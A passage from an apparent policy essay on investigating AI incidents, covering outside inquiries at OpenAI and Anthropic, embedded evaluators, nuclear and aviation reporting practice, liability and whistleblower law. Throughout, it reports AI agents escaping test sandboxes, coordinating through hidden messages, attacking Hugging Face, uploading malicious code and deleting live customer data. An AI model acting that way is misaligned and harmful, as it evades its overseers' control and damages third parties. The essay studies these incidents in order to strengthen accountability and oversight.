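It is harder to decide whether companies should also report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who want companies to report all incidents and near misses. They also note that wider duties would burden both the companies and the authorities that read the reports. The number of reports could be very large. Anthropic's first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and only a handful of them recorded serious incidents. As a compromise, labs might publish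 regular counts of near misses and report individually those that only luck or an outsider stopped. AISI's incident would qualify for an individual report, because a stranger who maintained a software project refused to approve Mythos 5's malicious code.

Reports have to come from people as well as automated monitors. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Under SB 53, members of the public can also report to the state, although few of them will know what happened inside a lab.

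Public databases are the easiest source to consult but contain the least information about causes. An entry may be correctly labelled "distributional bias", for example, without recording whether the fault came from the instructions given to human raters. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases generally lack logs, system details and information about tools. Developers have all of this but do not pool it with one another, and they have little incentive to share embarrassing findings. Governments can require the information and compare it across companies, but may lack the experts to interpret it.

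### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research shows in detail what a lab may let outsiders see. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked to add the last. OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and planned remedies were out of scope.

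Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. They had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. It gave them unredacted transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. It also supplied the AI model they used to read this material. They estimated the cost of that use at roughly $400,000 and took no other payment. They also talked in some depth with nine researchers.

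The return visits mattered because of how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. It found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, so agents that had refused to take part were likely to be missing. The later set of 1,196 covered agents that had used the message board in any way. To check that this set was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. An investigator who accepts a company's first selection without a similar check could misjudge how common the behaviour was.

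The investigators could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Taking a dangerous model out of use is sensible, but it rules out replay experiments. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what to ask for. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them. Statoil's emergency log on Snorre A had a similar fault, and in both cases this made it harder to tell what people could have known at each point.

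None of the seven questions would have led the investigators to the staff who answered the alert of 27 June or to whoever approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI had agreed only to an inquiry into its models, not into the company, so the investigators were not at fault for this omission. An MTO team with the same six days might have learned more about the causes by holding ten interviews than by reading another thousand transcripts.

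OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. In return, the investigators could describe the scope and terms, and a statement at the top tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions without an agreed description. OpenAI did remove some details of how it trained and used the research model. Such a statement is useful, and any outside inquiry could adopt it, because readers otherwise cannot tell a minor cut from a serious one.

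### Longer and closer access

Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four break-ins is broader. Anthropic says it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny had already improved the evidence.

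In autumn 2026 both labs went further and invited outsiders to work inside the company before anything had gone wrong.

| Arrangement | Length | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days | The agents' behaviour in July | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR's inquiry at Anthropic | Eight weeks, extendable | Four break-ins by Claude models | Employees may share confidential information |
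| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Continuing | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access and no veto on publication, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November | Four months | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or controls | Limited access, with the right to explain those limits publicly |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | On-site work, with findings for the company and the public |

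In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it to account but cannot publish everything, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. It says these outsiders should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

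OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms include a secure on-site environment, a dispute procedure, discussions with employees and disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

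Such assessors could be very useful to an investigation of causes. Someone already working in the building might see an alert while staff are still deciding how to respond, whereas Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement a month after the most important alert. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the danger from a model often comes as much from how the company runs and supervises it, including how staff respond to worrying behaviour, as from the model itself. This is close to the thinking behind MTO.

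The subjects agreed so far are narrower than that argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. These questions are important, but an assessor could answer them all without learning who is allowed to stop a run at the weekend. The METR team at Anthropic seems better placed to ask about this, since its members can move around more like employees.

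### METR's case for independent investigations

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, METR published a proposal on how outside researchers could investigate such cases, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants labs to log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in a May report, so the proposal was not a response to this case alone.

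Investigators would establish what the model did, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for what in training caused the behaviour and judge whether the company's remedies would fix it. For this, METR asks for access to the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, researchers would also retrain a model without some of the data to see what changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

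The OpenAI inquiry was one of these shorter versions. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced the behaviour. It still reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. This difference supports METR's argument for outside investigators better than any general point about conflicts of interest.

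METR would probably carry out many of the investigations it recommends. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. That money makes it less dependent on the labs, but it still needs their permission to investigate inside them, and it may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it hopes to be invited back. METR's proposal also concentrates on the model. It includes interviews with staff, but its questions would need to extend to deadlines, staffing and approvals to cover human, technical and organisational causes.

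### Nuclear and offshore practice

Before it had MTO, the nuclear industry learned that failing to share reports can lead to accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and its fuel was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time. Eighteen months later much the same thing happened there, and part of the core melted.

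American utilities founded INPO later in 1979, and one of its first tasks was to collect reports of events and pass on the lessons. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Members exchange reports in confidence, so they can describe their mistakes to others that run the same equipment without making them public. Government regulators exchange reports through a separate system, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

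Confidential exchange leaves the public dependent on regulators, who need legal powers to obtain information. Norwegian offshore companies must notify the regulator of serious incidents, and it can demand documents and order changes. Its power to hold back production, which it used after Snorre A, gives companies a strong reason to answer questions. In the United States, the NTSB can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over records. Both bodies publish their investigations, which include facts the companies would have had little reason to publish themselves, such as that Uber caught 18 operators using their phones and that staff at Hammerfest had reported melted filter holders seven times.

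The outsiders at OpenAI could ask for more data but had no power to demand it. OpenAI cooperated, but if it had refused, they could only have mentioned the refusal. An agreement also covers only the company that signs it, so if an incident involves a lab, a deployer and a supplier of tests, as the ones at Anthropic did, an investigator would need all three to agree. A regulator with the right powers could question them without their agreement.

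AI companies do share some information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in late May 2026, and Anthropic did not search its own records until July, after OpenAI's public disclosure. A short, confidential note to other labs in May might have prompted the same search two months earlier.

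The right people may not read a report even when it is shared. For example, the staff at Hammerfest had not heard of the earlier filter fire on a ship. Labs use much of the same software and the same outside suppliers, so each lab should assign someone to check whether another lab's incident could happen there.

### Objections to sharing

Activity logs can contain users' names, messages and medical or financial details, so Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted logs in reports and show complete ones to a few investigators. This helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data. Privacy is much less of a concern for the incidents inside OpenAI and Anthropic, because those agents were taking the companies' own tests. The transcripts should therefore contain few customers' conversations, although they may contain data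 stolen from outsiders.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle because training is often among the causes. A lab that explains exactly how it rewarded an agent may help its competitors. One reasonable solution is to let outsiders see the details but publish only their conclusions, provided they can also say when a redaction affects those conclusions. Many organisational findings don't need this protection. For example, OpenAI could disclose what evidence the person who approved the restart had seen without revealing anything about how it trains models. An agreement should specify who decides whether information is a trade secret, because a company may treat information that is merely embarrassing as if it were one.

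Incident reports can also help attackers, especially if they describe unrepaired flaws. Companies usually withhold details of ordinary software flaws until there is a fix, and the same practice would work for AI incidents. Much can be published afterwards. Anthropic released the whole transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so that other researchers could check the analysis.

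Each outsider given access is another possible target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held several labs' secrets at once would be a very attractive target. This risk is a good reason to have investigators work on the lab's premises and equipment, as they do at both companies. It does little to justify excluding them, since the labs' own security has also had flaws this year.

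Companies worry about competition law because exchanging plans or agreeing on release dates with rivals may break it. A report of a past incident need not include either. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Facts such as "agents used our package service to send messages" seem similar. Organisational causes are more sensitive because they can include commercial information, such as a decision to bring a release forward to beat a competitor. A lab could give that information to a regulator or an independent investigator, who could tell other labs that tests had been cut short without revealing whose launch date was the reason.

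## Blame, legal exposure and the reporting of causes

Investigators can see what an agent did from a transcript, but to learn why someone closed an alert or approved a restart, they usually have to ask that person. People who expect punishment say less. Pont, in a master's thesis on air safety, warns that blaming people for honest mistakes may effectively stop them from reporting.

The crash in Tempe shows how much a witness can have at stake. In 2019 a prosecutor decided that there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 different prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The NTSB could check the operator's account of what she had been doing against the tablet's records. Investigators would rarely have a similar way to check a manager's account of why a test had to restart on a certain day.

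### Protected inquiries and protected reports

Aviation deals with this problem partly by keeping safety inquiries separate from the courts. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Plaintiffs can still obtain a vehicle's speed data or question the operator, so the rule protects the board's conclusions more than the underlying facts.

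Confidential reporting covers smaller events. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the model for INPO's trial, American pilots send reports to NASA, which does not license pilots and removes their names before storing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days normally avoids a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

European law has its own version, known as "just culture". The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), a review of the EU's aviation reporting law, defines it as a culture in which employers and authorities do not punish people for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An online guide, *European Union Regulations*, quotes the test for losing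 protection, which is either wilful misconduct or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" along with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The technician at the invented chemical plant would keep his protection even if he had broken a written rule in his hurry. He would probably lose it if he had disabled the pump's cut-out to finish early, knowing what it was for.

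People will disagree about cases in between. A Lund University thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *Just culture declaration* (2018) asks companies to settle in advance who will judge such cases and how.

Software companies such as Google and Etsy popularised the "blameless" review. After an outage, the engineers involved write down what they did, saw and expected. The reviewers assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew at the time, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. Unlike a just culture, which includes a test for recklessness, a blameless review usually leaves that question to somebody else.

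### Whether people report more

In 2001, Denmark promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from penalties when they filed reports, and the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law that made this promise also made reporting compulsory, so the promise may not explain the whole increase.

The EU's figures have a similar weakness. The European Commission counted just over 200,000 reports in 2015, when the reporting law took effect, and 291,458 in 2019. Air traffic grew over the same period and more organisations had to set up reporting systems, which may explain some of the increase. Protection for reporters was also incomplete, because eleven countries had not named a body to enforce just culture. In small organisations, readers could work out who was involved from the circumstances, even without names. A lab would have the same difficulty, since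 only one or two people may be authorised to approve a restart.

It is harder still to show that the extra reports prevented accidents. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the law took effect, but it had been falling since 2014, and the Commission could not separate the law's effect from other factors. Some national authorities also complained that processing reports left little time to analyse them. Most of the evidence on blameless reviews is companies' accounts of their own experience. Protection seems likely to increase reporting, especially when combined with a duty to report, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

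### When police and regulators are also involved

Norway's petroleum regulator separates learning from enforcement less than aviation does. It investigates accidents, lists breaches of its own regulations and assists the police in criminal cases, so a driller who speaks to its investigators cannot assume that the answers will be used only for learning. After Snorre A, however, the company received the large fine. Fining the company leaves individual employees less exposed, but it also gives the company a reason to be careful about what they say.

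The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses leniency to get problems recorded. It normally issues no formal notice for a minor, non-wilful violation if the plant restores compliance and enters the problem in its system for tracking corrections. The plant must still fix the problem, and the commission's inspectors can check whether it did. An AI regulator could offer labs similar terms for near misses. It would have to withhold them from a lab that kept reporting the same near miss, because otherwise labs could report problems instead of fixing them.

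### Who a blameless review protects

There is a good case for a blameless review of the OpenAI on-call staff who advised on 27 June that a run did not need to stop. They had to judge an unfamiliar kind of alert on a Saturday, during a test in which models were told to hack. Punishing them would mainly teach future responders to escalate everything or to write down less.

Executives who accept a known risk are in a different position from on-call engineers, because they set the staffing, rules and deadlines that engineers inherit. If reviewers assume that everyone did the best they could with what they knew, they may never ask whether an executive knew about the danger and went ahead to meet a release date. The European definition of just culture covers "front-line operators or other persons", so it could protect managers as well, and few business decisions would meet its demanding test for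 recklessness. Protecting executives from punishment is acceptable as long as the decision still appears in the report. Investigators should describe what the person approving the release knew and which warnings that person had seen, just as they would for an engineer. Someone outside the chain of command, perhaps a board committee with an independent member, should decide whether the decision was reckless, so that executives do not judge themselves.

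A company can also avoid blaming its own staff while shifting the blame elsewhere. In its July account of the break-ins, Anthropic cited blameless culture and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for repairs, because it requires Anthropic to check a test environment even when a contractor built it, but it does not explain the failure. In the same post, Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with the contractor, Irregular. A month later, it wrote of "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment", which places the fault on the contractor's side. The later wording may only be a shorter description of the same problem, but an investigator would still need to know who misunderstood what, and a general acceptance of responsibility does not establish that.

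Contracts can shift blame to customers. The travel company's agreement with the lab might make the company responsible for everything the agent does with the permissions it receives. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model law that would void business-to-business contracts that offload a frontier developer's liability. The law would let courts divide liability among developers, distributors and deployers according to how much each contributed to the harm. To do that, a court would need much the same evidence as an MTO team.

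Companies can blame the model too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* describes a dispute over whether the July break-in demonstrated the models' abilities or OpenAI's failure. Jake Williams, a security specialist, called it a control failure, saying that a proper sandbox would have prevented what the models did. Calling an agent "rogue" can shift blame away from a lab, much as "operator error" once shifted it away from plant managers. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

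### Liability and what companies write down

In August, soon after the Hugging Face incident, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, reported that they had also asked OpenAI not to retaliate against staff whistleblowers. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, and OpenAI published its technical report two days later. A company facing a subpoena must expect opposing lawyers to read every sentence about what its staff knew, though nothing shows that this subpoena affected the report's wording. The demand to preserve records should at least help anyone investigating causes.

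Private lawsuits raise the same problem. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo argues that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Without it, a plaintiff has to show that the company was negligent in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Failures in these areas are largely the organisational causes that an MTO team looks for, so a candid report could supply most of the plaintiff's case.

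After a data breach, American companies often have their lawyers commission the inquiry so that they can claim its findings are privileged, meaning that opponents cannot obtain them. This practice is bad for learning, and it does not always protect the company. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its breach. The safest course for a company may then be to put less in writing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, using cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to make the case that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a lab that considered a risk and took sensible precautions, but much less so for one whose records show that managers read a warning and went ahead.

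Strict liability could ease the conflict, because a company that has to pay anyway has less to lose by admitting carelessness. Sweden and many other countries make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for nuclear damage and direct claims to the operator instead of its suppliers. Airlines owe passengers compensation up to a set limit regardless of fault. Both industries have been able to compensate victims and learn from accidents. Companies and their staff would still have some reasons to stay silent under strict liability, since fault also affects fines, reputations and careers.

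Congress is considering several changes to AI developers' liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would include Hugging Face. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Neither was law in early December 2026. In the EU, new product liability rules due to apply that month make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

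Under US securities law, a lab that sells shares to the public must also describe the material risks of its business, and investors can sue if its registration documents contain a material falsehood or a misleading omission. A series of escapes from test environments might well be material, so this duty could bring out incidents that a private company would have kept to itself. But the duty concerns what matters to investors, and a near miss that caused no loss may not qualify. A lab could also meet the duty with a warning that "our models may take unintended actions", which would not help an investigator find out who saw the last such action or what they did about it.

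### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose what their employer has done, while aviation's reporting schemes mainly help people disclose what they did themselves. Investigators of AI incidents need both kinds of disclosure, but the new laws concentrate on disclosures about employers.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To count as catastrophic under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.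 Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it, according to the law's text at FindLaw.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had wanted to warn the state on 28 June that agents were leaving one another messages and getting around their isolation. To know whether SB 53 protected the warning, the engineer would have had to work out whether responding to alerts counted as managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and then whether a few messages pointed to a billion dollars in damage. Many people would have kept quiet when faced with those questions. The law would also do little to protect an engineer who admitted to misjudging the alert, because it does not stop employers from disciplining people for their own mistakes.

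Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer a federal bill by Senator Chuck Grassley. It would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A version attached to the annual defence bill also covers contractors, which matters because firms like Irregular build some of the labs' tests. This lower threshold suits investigations better than requiring a legal violation, since the most useful warnings come while a problem still looks small. It would probably also produce more mistaken warnings, which someone would have to sort through.

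### Accountability and protected learning

The case for accountability is strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies told the Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that under voluntary disclosure the companies choose how much to reveal. The year's incidents support their argument. OpenAI decided which questions outsiders could study, and Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues that no industry should police itself (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations.

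Protecting witnesses makes employees more willing to answer questions, but it gives a company no reason to ask those questions or act on the answers. It also doesn't compensate people harmed by an agent, who have a claim to compensation however much the lab learns.

The aims of encouraging candid testimony and assigning liability conflict less if they apply to different parties. A law could protect what individuals tell a safety inquiry and bar its conclusions from lawsuits, while leaving the company liable and letting courts gather their own evidence. Plaintiffs would have to pay to repeat some of the investigation, and the law would sometimes protect a reckless manager. Those drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for testimony that investigators would otherwise not get, but only if the resulting reports are public and specific.

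### Rules for stating causes

Reports on serious incidents should therefore follow a few rules for stating causes. The table applies these rules to the case of the travel company whose agent deleted customer data on 6 May.

| Cause | Evidence | Confidence | Action, owner and deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab brought its release forward and skipped the tests of destructive commands | Minutes from March, interviews with the testers | High that it skipped them, moderate that they would have revealed the fault | The head of testing must sign a reason for every skipped test, from 1 July | An outsider compares planned and completed tests at the next release |
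| The IT manager turned off approval for deletions | Change log, interview | High | The IT director restores approval for live tables only, by 1 June | After three months, count the requests and how many people approved unread |
| Live tables had "old" in their names | The agent deleted live tables in 20 per cent of replays, and in 1 per cent after renaming | High | A database engineer renames the tables, by 20 May | Repeat the replays with each new model |
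| Training discouraged the agent from asking questions | Comparison with the previous model only | Low | The lab's training lead tests a version rewarded for asking, by 1 September | Publish the result either way |

A report should give several causes rather than one, partly because removing one cause leaves others that can produce the same harm. Naming a single cause also gives everyone else a reason to stop reading, as the NTSB's "probable cause" did for Uber. To avoid suggesting that nobody is responsible because everybody contributed, the report can state what each party decided and, where the evidence allows, how much difference the decision made. Giving the evidence and confidence for each cause lets readers challenge one without rejecting the whole report. It also discourages investigators from presenting a guess about training as firmly as an entry in a change log. Two teams may rate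 the same evidence differently, so each confidence rating needs a sentence explaining it.

Preliminary and final reports should be separate documents. European aviation organisations have 30 days for a preliminary analysis and normally three months for a final one, though many in the industry told the European Commission that 30 days was too short. A preliminary AI report should cover the known facts, the immediate repairs and the open questions. It should leave the causes for later, because early explanations may need revising, as Anthropic's July explanation did. The final report should list what has changed since the first and explain why. The public may have to wait months for an explanation, and journalists will have lost interest by then. But a wrong early explanation is worse, because a lab may base its repairs on it.

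Every final report should cover organisational causes. Investigators rarely reach these causes unprompted, so a lab should have to describe the decisions that gave the agent its access, task and safeguards, and give the role of each person who made them. The rule should require investigators to look for organisational causes but not to find any, because compulsory findings could lead to empty phrases about "safety culture" or invented faults. A team that finds no organisational cause should state whom it interviewed, which records it read and which decisions it examined. A company's lawyers will object to this rule more strongly than to any other, and their objection will be reasonable unless the report's conclusions have legal protection.

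Each corrective action needs an owner, a deadline and a check by someone other than the owner. Companies may resist publishing deadlines, because a missed one would look bad in court. US federal courts bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but that rule would not, and should not, excuse a company that promised a repair, failed to make it and then had the same incident again. The check should test whether the measure works rather than whether someone has installed it. For an automatic shutdown like the one that failed at OpenAI in September, that means setting off an alert on a Sunday without warning and timing how long the run continues. These checks will take staff time, so labs should reserve the full procedure for serious incidents and for near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious.
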